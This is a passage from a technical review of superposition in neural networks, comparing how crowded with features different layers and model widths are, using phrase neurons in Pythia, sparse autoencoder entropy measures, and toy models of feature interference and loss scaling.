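The length of *dᵢˡ* measures how much latent *i* contributes in layer *l*. A latent with long directions in two layers represents a feature present in both, and a latent whose direction is zero in a layer is absent there. If we took *zᵢ* times the length of *dᵢˡ* as the latent's activation in layer *l*, we could compute *F* for every layer from the same dictionary, seed and training data. The layers may have different widths, because each has its own directions. The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues instead uses the same direction for a latent in every layer, which is possible within one model's residual stream but not between models of different widths.

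A crosscoder would also help with features that are spread over several layers. Templeton and colleagues call this "cross-layer superposition" and studied the residual stream partly to reduce the problem. Training on inputs altered to cause mistakes can increase *F*, and Bereska and colleagues suggest using a crosscoder to compare the network before and after such training, which could show whether it had added features or replaced old ones.

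The penalty in the basic loss can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model and make the other model's *F* too low. Suppose two models share a feature with strength 2 in the first and 0.4 in the second, and λ = 1. The penalty takes λ/2 off each strength, so the crosscoder gives the feature a strength of 1.5 in the first model and zero in the second. Rescaling both models' activations to the same average size reduces this bias but does not remove it, since individual features may still differ in strength.

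The other artefact is duplication. The penalty on one shared latent is *z* times the sum of its two direction lengths, and two separate latents, one for each model, have the same total penalty. Only the limited size of the dictionary favors sharing, so a large crosscoder may represent one common feature as two latents that each look exclusive to one model. This would not change *F* for either model, but a count over the whole dictionary would include the feature twice. Fixing the number of active latents instead of penalizing their activation helps with both problems. It doesn't shrink weak features, and a shared latent then uses one of the *k* places where two separate ones would use two.

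Crosscoders need paired activations, usually from the same token at the same position, so they are hard to apply to models with different tokenizers. Each latent's activation *zᵢ* also depends on all the layers, so the latent may help reconstruct an early layer using information that appears only in a later one. An *F* computed for the early layer would then partly reflect the later layer.

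## Superposition at different depths

Comparing the layers of one transformer avoids some of the problems described so far, because every layer has the same width, tokenizer and training data. Activation scale, outliers and SAE quality still vary between layers. In most comparisons, the early layers of language models appear more crowded than the middle ones. The most detailed evidence concerns one kind of feature, two-word phrases, in one family of models.

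### Two-word phrases in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a large text collection called the Pile. They took the thousand most common word pairs in the collection and dropped those in which one word strongly predicts the other. They then picked 21 of the remaining pairs whose meaning differs from that of either word alone, such as "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "social security".

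For each phrase, Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that separated it almost perfectly from word pairs that share only one of its words. On 300 million tokens of more varied text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of Pythia-70M responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". All the phrase neurons had higher recall than precision, so they missed few occurrences of their phrase but also responded to other text. Adding the activations of three such neurons picked out "social security" almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues show similar sets of neurons for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-1B.

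Layer numbers start at 0. In each Pythia block, the attention and MLP layers read the residual stream in parallel, so the neurons in MLP layer 0 receive only the current token. MLP layer 1 is the first that can detect a phrase.

Gurnee and colleagues favor the explanation that early layers join tokens into more useful units. A tokenizer splits text in ways that have little to do with meaning. For example, "Harvard" is a single token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. A model that predicts text well needs to represent the whole word, as well as names, set phrases and other common sequences. There may be far more of these units than tokens in the vocabulary or neurons in a layer.

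### Why phrases can share neurons cheaply

Only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. This makes phrases mutually exclusive, which removes the worst kind of interference.

Suppose a layer has ten neurons and represents each phrase with a different set of three. There are 120 such sets, so the layer can represent 120 phrases. To detect a phrase, we add up the activations of its three neurons. If only one phrase is present and every active neuron has an activation of 1, the sum is 3 for that phrase and at most 2 for any other, because two different sets share at most two neurons. A threshold between 2 and 3 therefore identifies the phrase without error. If two phrases with no neurons in common occurred together, six neurons would be active and 20 sets would have a sum of 3, so 18 of the detections would be false.

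Gurnee and colleagues distinguish these two situations in general terms. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the network has to detect that an overlapping one is absent. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network has to detect each at the right strength, which is much harder with the usual nonlinear functions. If two independent features each occur on 1 percent of tokens, exactly one is present on about 2 percent of tokens and both on 0.01 percent. Making the features ten times rarer makes the first case about ten times rarer and the second a hundred times rarer. Rare features therefore have little simultaneous interference, and mutually exclusive features have none.

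A layer of 2,048 neurons, the size in Pythia-70M, could not detect a different phrase with each of its roughly 1.4 billion sets of three neurons, because its weights would have to specify which words make up each phrase. Detecting "social security" means computing that "social" and "security" are both present, an operation called AND. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on layers that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs. With a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, the length of the list can grow no faster than *m*²/log *m*, where *m* is the number of neurons. In contrast, the number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with *m*. For 2,048 neurons, *m*²/log *m* is about 550,000, which leaves room for far more phrases than neurons, although the result omits constant factors and does not limit a network built for one particular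 list.

### The weight signature by layer

Gurnee and colleagues get their trend in superposition across depth from the weight signature, the product of a neuron's input weight norm and its bias, which they computed for every MLP neuron in all seven models. The strongly negative values were mostly in the first quarter of the layers: the first one or two of six in Pythia-70M, the first four of 16 in Pythia-1B and the first eight of 32 in Pythia-6.9B. The phrase probes do not measure how superposition changes with depth, because the examples come from a few early layers.

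One weakness is that detecting phrases produces a negative signature even without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) as a way for one neuron to compute the AND of two features *x* and *y*. If the two features lie at right angles, the neuron's input weights have a norm of √2 and its bias is −1, so the product of the two is −1.41. In their toy model, five features that share two dimensions give a product of only −0.54. A layer with a separate neuron for every phrase would therefore have the signature too. The signature's concentration in early layers is good evidence that those layers contain many detectors with high thresholds, but weaker evidence that the detectors are shared.

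The learned gains before each MLP layer could also produce part of the trend. These gains grow with depth in many language models, and larger gains weaken the signature even if the computation stays the same.

The first quarter of the layers also includes layer 0, where phrase detection is impossible. Single tokens are mutually exclusive as well, so layer 0 could use the same kind of overlap for features of individual tokens. But this account does not explain why a 32-layer model would need eight layers to join words that one attention layer can bring together. Perhaps one MLP layer is too small to hold all the phrases the model has learned.

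### Neurons for French and Go code

Gurnee and colleagues also probed for 27 properties of whole passages: nine natural languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of text, such as patents. For these, they found neurons that each seem to represent a single property, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in layer 6 of Pythia-1B responds to the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. In Pythia-70M, setting a single French neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8 percent on average but barely changed the loss on other text.

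It is hard to show that these neurons respond to nothing else. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stay inactive in code comments. A neuron could also respond to a feature too rare to appear in any sample of reasonable size. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot rule this out and describe the neurons only as apparently monosemantic.

They expect the language of a text to get a dedicated neuron because it affects the prediction of nearly every word and a model has to infer it from many small clues. The inferred value is more like a probability than a yes or no, so small values are hard to distinguish from interference. Toy models support this second point, since Elhage and colleagues rarely found more than five continuous features in two dimensions, while a later experiment packed in many more yes-or-no features. Those features were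 also mutually exclusive, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two properties allowed the denser packing.

Mutual exclusivity cannot explain the difference between French and "social security". A passage is usually in only one language, so French and Greek are nearly as exclusive as two phrases. Gurnee and colleagues describe a hypothetical network in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, and other information in the residual stream shows which is meant. If the account is right, the frequency of the feature and the gradual evidence for it must explain most of the difference.

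The comparison between early and middle layers is also a comparison between phrase features and context features. The probes used the activations on one token for phrases and the average over a passage for context. Pythia-1B has 131,072 neurons, so finding clean neurons for some of 27 context features is little evidence about the rest of a middle layer. Some high-level features also lack a neuron of their own. For example, a probe that distinguished true from false statements needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90 percent accuracy. The middle layers contain some neurons that we can interpret alone, but the probes do not show that these layers represent fewer features per neuron overall.

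### The entropy profile of Pythia-70M

A measure that covers whole layers would suit that question better. Bereska and colleagues computed *F*, the number of effective features, at 19 points in Pythia-70M: the token embedding, and the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in each of the six layers. They used other researchers' SAEs and 20,000 passages from the Pile, each cut to 512 characters.

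*F* rose in the early layers to a peak at MLP layer 1, fell through the middle layers, then rose again before dropping at the end. MLP outputs had the largest number of effective features, followed by the residual stream and then attention outputs. Bereska and colleagues connect this order to earlier work that describes MLP layers as storing knowledge and attention as moving information between tokens.

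The peak's location fits the phrase account, since MLP layer 1 is the first that can combine words. Its height is less certain, because the paper gives 5,600 effective features in its text and 10,000 in a figure caption. The caption's ratio of 20 holds only if *N* is 512, the length of the MLP output. With the layer's 2,048 neurons as *N*, *F* would have to be 40,960, but it cannot exceed the SAE's 32,768 latents.

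Nothing in the paper explains the gap between 5,600 and 10,000. A small sample is unlikely to be the cause, because *F* had stopped rising by 20,000 samples. The gap could affect the shape of the profile as well as the height of the peak. The text gives no value for any other layer, so the shape comes entirely from the figure. If the figure and the text used different procedures, a corrected value of 5,600 might not be the highest of any layer. The ranking also rests on one SAE per point, because the three random seeds in this analysis changed only the order in which the researchers sampled the text.

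Outliers could produce the dip in *F* in the middle layers. They can lower *F* even if the features stay the same, especially in short passages like these, and in Pythia-160M they dominate the middle layers more than the early and late ones. If Pythia-70M follows the same pattern, *F* in its residual stream would fall in the middle layers and rise afterwards without any change in superposition. Outliers may affect MLP outputs less, since they build up in the residual stream.

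The later rise could come partly from growth in the residual stream's norm, which weakens the effect of a fixed λ. Both values for MLP layer 1 are far below the dictionary's size limit of 32,768, so the limit does not affect them. Repeating the profile without the dominant direction and with normalized activations would test both explanations.

The MLP outputs may rank high only because 2,048 neurons are compressed into 512 dimensions. A profile of the neurons, measured before the output weights are applied, would show whether MLP layers also compute more features than they have neurons.

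### Intrinsic dimension

Bereska and colleagues compare their profile with measurements of intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe the set of a layer's activations. They cite 2019 work by Ansuini and colleagues in which intrinsic dimension follows a "hunchback" shape, rising in early layers and then falling. The Pythia-70M profile is only partly similar because it rises a second time.

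Intrinsic dimension and *F* can also move in opposite directions, because intrinsic dimension depends mainly on how many features vary at the same time, while *F* depends on how many are in use over the whole sample. If a layer represents 1,000 mutually exclusive features, each with its own direction and a variable strength, every activation lies on one of 1,000 lines, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. *F* is 1,000 if the features are equally common and the SAE finds them. If instead ten features at right angles are all active on every input and vary independently, the intrinsic dimension is 10 and *F* is at most about 10. A layer full of phrase detectors should have a high *F* without an especially high intrinsic dimension, so agreement between the profiles is not strong support for either.

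### The opposite trend in image classifiers

Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They contrast this with transformer language models, whose first MLP layer often has extremely polysemantic neurons.

They explain both trends by how rare the features are. The early layers of an image classifier detect edges and simple textures, which occur in almost every picture. Later layers detect more specific features, such as a particular kind of ear, which most pictures lack. In their toy models, rarer features lead to more superposition, so an image classifier should have more of it in later layers. A language model's early features are already rare, since any given word is absent from most positions in a text. Some later features, such as the language of a passage, are active on every token of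 many passages.

On this view, a layer's superposition depends on how rare its features are, and depth has no effect of its own. This explanation fits both cases, but researchers proposed it after seeing the trends. Testing it would require an estimate of how common each layer's features are that doesn't rely on the estimate of superposition. In addition, the InceptionV1 result is about polysemantic neurons, which can have causes other than superposition.

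A newer result on ResNet-50, another image classifier, agrees with the InceptionV1 result but adds little to it. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, collected the 50 image patches that most activated each channel, the equivalent of a neuron in such networks. They converted the patches into vectors with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and grouped the vectors into two to five clusters. Their index multiplies three scores, each compared with chance: how well separated the clusters are, how well they match the images' labels, and how clearly a text description fits each cluster. Channels in the last of the network's four stages scored significantly higher than channels in the third.

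The first of the three scores, the separation score, does not work as described. To find its chance level, Gupta and Kumar rotate all 50 vectors together and cluster them again. But the score depends only on the distances between the vectors, and rotation leaves those unchanged. The chance level therefore equals the real score, apart from randomness in the clustering, and every channel gets about the same value. As a result, the index mostly reflects the other two scores, which favor late layers for reasons other than superposition. A channel that responds to two breeds of dog can produce two clusters that match two labels, although most people would say it responds to dogs. Late channels also respond to larger parts of the image, which are easier to name.

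### Evidence from newer language models

SAE suites now cover every layer of some newer models, but their developers usually report how well the SAEs work, not how many features they find. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active per token. To evaluate the SAEs, the team replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of its original performance the model kept.

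In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, the SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in layers 0 and 1. They did much worse in layers 2 to 4, then gradually improved through the remaining layers. He and colleagues suggest that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which features are more mixed. If an SAE with a fixed dictionary size and a fixed number of active latents does worse on layers with more features, then the most crowded layers in Qwen3-1.7B are in roughly the same place as the phrase neurons in Pythia-1B.

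Two results make that interpretation doubtful. First, SAEs for attention outputs preserved the least performance in Qwen3-1.7B, so attention would be the most crowded part of that model if poor recovery meant many features. In Pythia-70M, however, attention outputs had the fewest effective features. The two models may differ, but more likely recovery also depends on how sensitive later layers are to errors. Second, the SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance at nearly every layer, with no dip to match the loss of performance. This is weak evidence against crowding, because outliers can dominate the variance, as they do in some layers of Qwen3-8B. Strong outliers that first appear in layers 2 to 4 of Qwen3-1.7B could take up active latents and leave the rest of the activation poorly reconstructed.

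Llama 3.2 1B has features similar to the French neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 540 latents specific to one language among about two million across all layers, most of them in the middle to late layers. Latents shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly, but those shared by nine to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. This is good evidence of where language features appear, and it roughly agrees with the Pythia results. However, the 540 latents are 0.03 percent of the dictionaries, too few to show how crowded those layers are.

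*Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* (2022) found a pattern closer to the one in Pythia-70M. It selected the neurons most relevant to each grammatical property, such as being a noun or a verb, and counted those selected for several properties. In CAMeLBERT, an Arabic model of the same type as BERT, these shared neurons were mostly in the lower layers and the last ones, with fewer in the middle. The paper suggests that the increase near the end comes from the training objective. Some neurons were shared by determiners, adjectives and nouns, which often occur together and may have a feature in common, so a shared neuron need not represent unrelated features.

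Some SAE researchers assume the opposite. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) trained SAEs on a language model with eight layers and 896 dimensions, using 3 latents per dimension in the first two layers, 4 in the next three and 5 in the last three, and gave the higher density of features in later layers as the reason. ψ cannot exceed the number of latents per dimension, so its cap rises from 3 to 5 with depth, and ψ measured with these SAEs could rise with depth simply because the dictionaries get larger. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) chose a layer five sixths of the way through models of the GPT-4 series and three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, because such layers should contain many features. Neither choice is a measurement, and both may be compatible with crowded early MLP layers, because the residual stream can keep accumulating features computed in earlier layers.

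### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained a multi-layer SAE with one dictionary for the residual stream at every layer. This removes several sources of difference between layers, including the random seed and, because they standardized the activations, activation scale.

On any single token, a latent was often active at only one layer, though they had expected it to stay active in later layers because the residual stream carries information forward. The active layer varied with the token, so over ten million tokens the same latent was active at many layers. A single latent's variation across layers was about a hundred times greater when they pooled all tokens than when they looked at one token at a time. In larger Pythia models, neighboring layers had more similar activations and latents tended to stay active over more layers.

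This complicates any comparison by depth. If a feature's direction shifts slightly from layer to layer, separate SAEs will count it once per layer, and adding up *F* over layers will overstate how many features the model has. A feature that the network represents through weak activity at several layers might not appear in any single-layer count. Lawson and colleagues did not compute *F* for each layer, but we could do so by running their single dictionary on one layer at a time, then compare the shares. The values would still depend on how the dictionary divides its latents among the layers, although that division would come from one training run instead of several.

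### Do the measures agree on the same layers?

| Evidence | Network | Most crowded layers | Least crowded layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase neurons | Pythia-1B, 16 layers | Layers 1 to 3, the source of the examples | No comparison |
| Weight signature | Seven Pythia models | First quarter of the MLP layers | The rest |
| SAE entropy | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | MLP layer 1 | Middle layers, then a second rise |
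| Performance kept after SAE reconstruction | Qwen3-1.7B, 28 layers | Layers 2 to 4, if poor recovery means crowding | Layers 0 and 1, and later layers |
| Neurons shared by grammatical properties | CAMeLBERT | Lower and last layers | Middle layers |
| Share of polysemantic neurons | InceptionV1 | Later layers | Early layers |
| Polysemanticity index | ResNet-50 | Last stage | Third stage |

The probe, weight and entropy results agree best on layer 1 of Pythia-70M. That layer contains the neuron for "prime factors", has the highest *F* in the figure and falls at least partly within the first quarter of the network. The weight signature stays weak after the first quarter, while *F* rises again late in the network. Both results could be right, since the signature describes how neurons read features and *F* was computed on what the layers write to the residual stream. The probe results cannot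 resolve this difference, because the study did not look for the same features at every depth.

Repeated words could make early layers look crowded by some measures, as Ait Hou and Hwa found. The phrase probes mostly avoid this problem because the comparison text contains the words of each phrase in other combinations. For single-neuron measures, Ait Hou and Hwa estimated the effect in GPT-2 by subtracting the part of each neuron's polysemanticity score that a shared word would explain. This reclassified 6.5 percent of the neurons marked as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4 percent on average over all layers. They regard these figures as a lower bound because the correction covered only 50 neurons per word.

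A related problem with SAEs is that some latents respond to a word regardless of its meaning. In GPT-2, 18 to 32 percent of the latents active on words with two meanings responded about equally to both, and a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result. If many latents in early layers respond to words rather than meanings, *F* in those layers partly counts the different words in the sample. A copy of Pythia-70M with random weights would show how much of the peak at MLP layer 1 comes from the text. If the peak also appeared in that copy, it would not be evidence that the model had learned to join words.

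Common SAE designs also make it hard to test whether rarity explains the trends. If an SAE has *D* latents and keeps *k* of them active on every token, each latent is active on an average of *k*/*D* of the tokens, whatever the layer contains. With *k* = 32 and 32,768 latents, that average is about 0.1 percent. He and colleagues aimed for the same average number of active latents in all their layers, so their SAEs have the same limitation. Estimating how often features occur would require labeled features, or SAEs whose number of active latents can differ between layers for reasons other than activation scale.

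## Superposition at different widths and model sizes

A wider layer has more room for features, so it might have less superposition. That depends partly on whether "less superposition" means fewer features per dimension, less overlap between features, or more neurons that each respond to a single feature. Larger models usually also learn more features, so these quantities can move in opposite directions.

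### Three quantities that can move apart

Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions represents 10,000 features, and a layer with 4,096 dimensions represents 160,000. In both layers, the average squared overlap between features is as small as possible. On a typical token, 20 features are active in the narrow layer and 200 in the wide one, all with strength 1. If the overlaps have random signs, the typical error in reading a feature is the square root of the product of the number of active features and the average squared overlap.

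| | 512 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 19.5 | 39.1 |
| Average squared overlap | 0.0019 | 0.00024 |
| Typical interference | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The wide layer has twice as many features per dimension, but its average squared overlap is about an eighth as large. Its interference is slightly higher because more features are active at once. Superposition would appear to have fallen if a researcher measured only overlaps, and to have risen if they counted features.

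Counting monosemantic neurons, those with one meaning, is also ambiguous. If 500 of 2,048 neurons are monosemantic in a small model and 2,000 of 16,384 in a large one, the number has quadrupled but the share has halved. Features can also share neurons even when a model has enough for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study of such models by Lecomte and colleagues, in which random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and a sparsity penalty or noise during training can keep them there.

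### Probing seven sizes of Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues ran their sparse probes for more than 100 features on all seven Pythia models. The features came from ten collections, including parts of speech, programming languages, two-word phrases and facts about people. They first trained each probe on many neurons, then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained it. For each model, they took each feature's best F1 score over all layers and averaged these scores within each collection.

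On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given score, but the pattern differed between collections. Programming languages and facts about people became detectable with fewer neurons as the models grew, while the number needed for parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of the text, such as capitalization or spacing, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

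Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes. First, models may learn features roughly in order of how much each one reduces the loss. Even the smallest Pythia model would then have learned parts of speech, and adding neurons would make little difference to how models represent them. Rarer features, such as a person's occupation, would get a dedicated neuron only in a larger model. The second cause is splitting, in which a large model replaces one broad neuron with several narrower ones.

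Splitting lowers the score of a one-neuron probe even when every neuron has a single meaning. In the earlier example of text in capital letters, a small model has one neuron and a larger model has three, one for each case. If the three cases are equally common, each of the larger model's neurons has a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓ for capital letters, which gives an F1 of 0.5, while the small model's neuron scores 1. The larger model would need all three neurons to score 1, so the probe would make its representation look less sparse.

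Similarly, the verb probe in Pythia-6.9B selected a neuron that responds to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones, so it has high precision and low recall. Gurnee and colleagues warn that if larger models use more specific features, the same labeled examples may not suit models of different sizes equally well.

Large models also give a one-neuron probe more neurons to choose from, about 524,000 in Pythia-6.9B against 12,000 in Pythia-70M. If one neuron in 100,000 fit a feature's examples for some unrelated reason, we would expect to find 0.1 such neurons in the small model and five in the large one. Taking the best layer adds to this advantage, because the large model has 32 layers and the small one has six. Repeating the probes on random samples of 12,000 neurons from each model would show how much of the trend remains. Without that control, the results support the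 claim that some features gain a dedicated neuron with scale, but they are weak evidence that a typical neuron in a large model represents fewer features.

### The French neuron

Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in Pythia-70M, but by only 0.2 percent when Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test in Pythia-6.9B. Measuring in percentages does not explain the gap, because the larger model starts from a lower loss, so the same absolute increase would be a larger percentage there.

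This test measures how much the rest of the network relies on one neuron, and many arrangements, with quite different amounts of superposition, could produce the small effect. The large model might have 40 neurons that respond only to French, so that removing one would do little harm. It might have separate neurons for French verbs and French names, so that removing one would affect only part of the text. Or it might spread its representation of French over hundreds of neurons that also serve other features.

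A better comparison would remove the neurons most specific to French, one at a time, until the loss on French text rose by the same amount in both models, and then compare how much the loss rose on other text. If the large model's French neurons also represented other features, removing them should raise the loss on text unrelated to French. A probe alone might miss some French neurons, because once it has one good French neuron, a second that fires on the same examples adds nothing to its score.

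### Weak and strong superposition in a toy model

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of width with a toy model that keeps the number of features *n* fixed while the width *m* changes. Each input is a list of *n* feature values. Feature *i* is active with probability *p*ᵢ, and its value when active is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The model multiplies the list by a weight matrix to get *m* numbers, uses the same weights to turn these back into *n* numbers, then adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the input. Each row of the matrix is the direction for one feature, and the model ignores a feature if its row has a length near zero.

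Weight decay determined how many features the model represented. With ordinary decay at a suitable strength, the model represented about *m* features, mainly the most common ones, with little overlap, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. When they replaced the decay with a term that pulls every row toward length 1, the model represented all *n* features at every width, which they call strong superposition.

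Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the model ignores. The average squared strength of an active feature is 4/3, so the total is approximately

$$L \approx \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i>m} p_i$$

If the frequencies follow a power law, *p*ᵢ ∝ 1/*i*^α with α above 1, and there are far more features than dimensions, this sum is proportional to 1/*m*^(α−1). Other frequency distributions give different curves.

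Liu and colleagues trained models with 10,240 features and widths *m* from 8 to 1,024. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlap between feature directions, and it fell roughly as 1/*m* for very different distributions of feature frequency. The fitted exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequency fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when it fell as a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when it fell linearly. For a power law with exponent α = 1.5, doubling the width would reduce the loss by 29 percent under weak superposition and by half under strong superposition.

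The 1/*m* rule fails when a few features are much more common than the rest. In the strong regime, the exponent was close to 1 or 2(α − 1), whichever is larger, so it rises above 1 when α exceeds 1.5. Liu and colleagues explain that only about *m*²/2 directions can all have small, nearly equal overlaps, so the model gives these directions to common features and packs the rare ones together, where they can overlap strongly. This is their account of what they observed; they did not solve the model mathematically.

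In the strong regime, the number of features per dimension is *n*/*m*, so doubling the width halves it. In the weak regime, it stays near 1 at every width. Both results depend on *n* being fixed, but a language model can use extra width to learn more features.

### From partial to full representation

Width alone can also change how many features a toy model represents. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on an average input. They counted the represented features with a formula based on the lengths *s*ᵢ of the features' directions:

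$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4}$$

This is a Hill number of order 2, computed from each feature's share of the total squared length. If *k* directions have the same length and the others have length zero, *r* = *k*.

In narrow models, some features were represented by directions of substantial length and the others had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were equally common. The model represented more features as its width grew, until it represented all of them at a critical width. The number of features per dimension, *r*/*m*, was above 1 at every width and peaked near the critical width. Widening a model therefore raises *r*/*m* below the critical width and lowers it above. As long as *r* is several times *m*, the average squared overlap is close to 1/*m* on both sides of the critical width, so it keeps falling as the model widens, whether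 *r*/*m* is rising or falling.

The transition comes from a comparison of costs. Ignoring a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with the width. Guo and colleagues find that the two costs become comparable at a critical width of about

$$m^* \sim \bar{E}\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

where *Ē* is the average number of active features. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this gives 265, times a constant that the formula leaves out. With 100 active, it gives 461. Below the critical width, the loss hardly depends on width, and well above it the loss falls as 1/*m*. If some features are more common than others, the transition happens at a larger width, because the model represents the rarest features last.

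Language models may have a similar transition. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. When the width was below a value given by a formula of this kind, the loss stopped falling at a floor. But nobody knows *n* or *Ē* for a language model, and both may grow with its size. If they do, all the models in a family could lie on the same side of the transition, and we could not use the toy model to predict whether their features per dimension should rise or fall.

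Mathematical limits on storage also depend strongly on the number of active features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, asked how wide a layer must be to store *n* features when at most *k* are active at once. A width proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is enough if any decoding procedure is allowed. Reading each feature with a single dot product requires a width that grows almost as fast as *k*², and *k*² log *n* is enough. This larger width is enough because it can hold *n* directions whose pairwise overlaps are all smaller than ε/*k*, so *k* active features with strengths of at most 1 cannot change any reading by more than ε.

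For a fixed *k*, doubling the width therefore roughly squares the number of features that fit. A layer with room for 10,000 features would have room for about 100 million at twice the width. But if *k* doubles, a layer read by dot products must be about four times as wide to store the same features. These results limit what a layer could store while staying accurate on every combination of *k* features. A trained layer may store far less, so they do not predict how *r* changes with width in a language model.

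### Token directions in four model families

Liu and colleagues compared their toy model with four families of language models: OPT from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, GPT-2 in four sizes, Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion, and Pythia from 70 million to 12 billion. The average squared overlap between the rows of the output head fell with model width *m* roughly as 1/*m*, as the toy model predicts under strong superposition. They described the data as quite noisy and did not fit a line to the overlaps.

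Random directions give the same curve, since their squared overlaps also average 1/*m*. The best possible arrangement is hardly different. Put the dot products of all pairs of *n* directions in an *n* × *n* table, including each direction with itself. The table's diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to *n*, and at most *m* of them are nonzero. The sum of all the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the *m* nonzero ones are equal, at *n*²/*m*. Subtracting the *n* diagonal entries and dividing by the *n*(*n* − 1) remaining ones gives the minimum average already stated for the output head:

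$$\frac{n^2/m - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the two values are:

| Width (*m*) | Random directions | Smallest possible average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.001953 | 0.001933 | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.000977 | 0.000957 | 2.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.000244 | 0.000224 | 8.2% |

The value for a random arrangement falls by a factor of eight between widths of 512 and 4,096, while the value for the best arrangement is at most 8 percent lower than the random one at any given width. That gap is too small to detect in noisy data, so the fall with width is not evidence that training gives larger models a better arrangement.

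The 1/*m* result rules out even mild bunching of the rows. If every pair of rows had a cosine similarity of 0.05, the average squared overlap would be 0.0025 at any width, which is about ten times the random value at a width of 4,096.

The spread of the overlaps would be a better test than their average, because all the overlaps are the same size in the best arrangements geometry allows, while random directions have overlaps of many sizes. Liu and colleagues found that the common features in their toy models usually had a smaller spread than random directions, particularly when feature frequencies were similar, so training had improved on chance. For the language models, they compared only the average squared overlap with the theory. They had already computed the variance as a step toward that average, so comparing it with the variance for random directions would take little extra work.

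Interference can be high even when the rows of the output head are well spread. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer stores a feature along one direction and a later step reads it along another. One feature interferes with another when its storage direction overlaps with the other's reading direction. The rows of the output head are reading directions, so their overlaps measure interference only if the last layer stores each token along that token's own row. Liu and colleagues assume this when they derive the effect of overlap on a language model's loss.

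### The loss exponent

Besides measuring overlaps, Liu and colleagues found that no row of any output head had a length near zero, so each model represents its whole vocabulary in far fewer dimensions than it has tokens. The average row length hardly depended on width, as their account of the loss requires. They also counted token frequencies with each family's tokenizer on four collections of text, and the power-law exponents were close to 1. At such exponents, the toy model's loss falls as 1/*m* under strong superposition.

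They then measured each model's loss on the four text collections and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

where *C* and *a* are the same for every model, and *L*₀ is a separate constant for each combination of family and text. The fitted exponent *a* was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results, by multiplying the exponent of loss with parameter count, 0.35, by that of parameter count with width, 2.52.

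An exponent near 1 fits the theory, but these models differ in more than width. If the parameter count grows as *m*²·⁵ and is roughly proportional to *m*² times the number of layers, depth grows roughly as the square root of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth should contribute to the loss. They suggest that this part of the loss behaves like the part due to width because designers balance depth and width, but they could not test this. Other theories also predict a loss that falls as 1/*m*. One they cite treats a model's parameters as many noisy attempts at the same task, whose noise averages out as the model grows. They think it applies mainly when a model has more parameters than it needs.

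Shi and colleagues conclude that the matching exponents support an empirical connection, but that its mechanism is not yet established. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. The most direct way to test this would be to train language models that differ only in width. So far, the exponent shows that loss falls as models get larger at about the rate the toy model predicts, but it doesn't measure how many features the models' intermediate layers represent.

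### Trading depth for width

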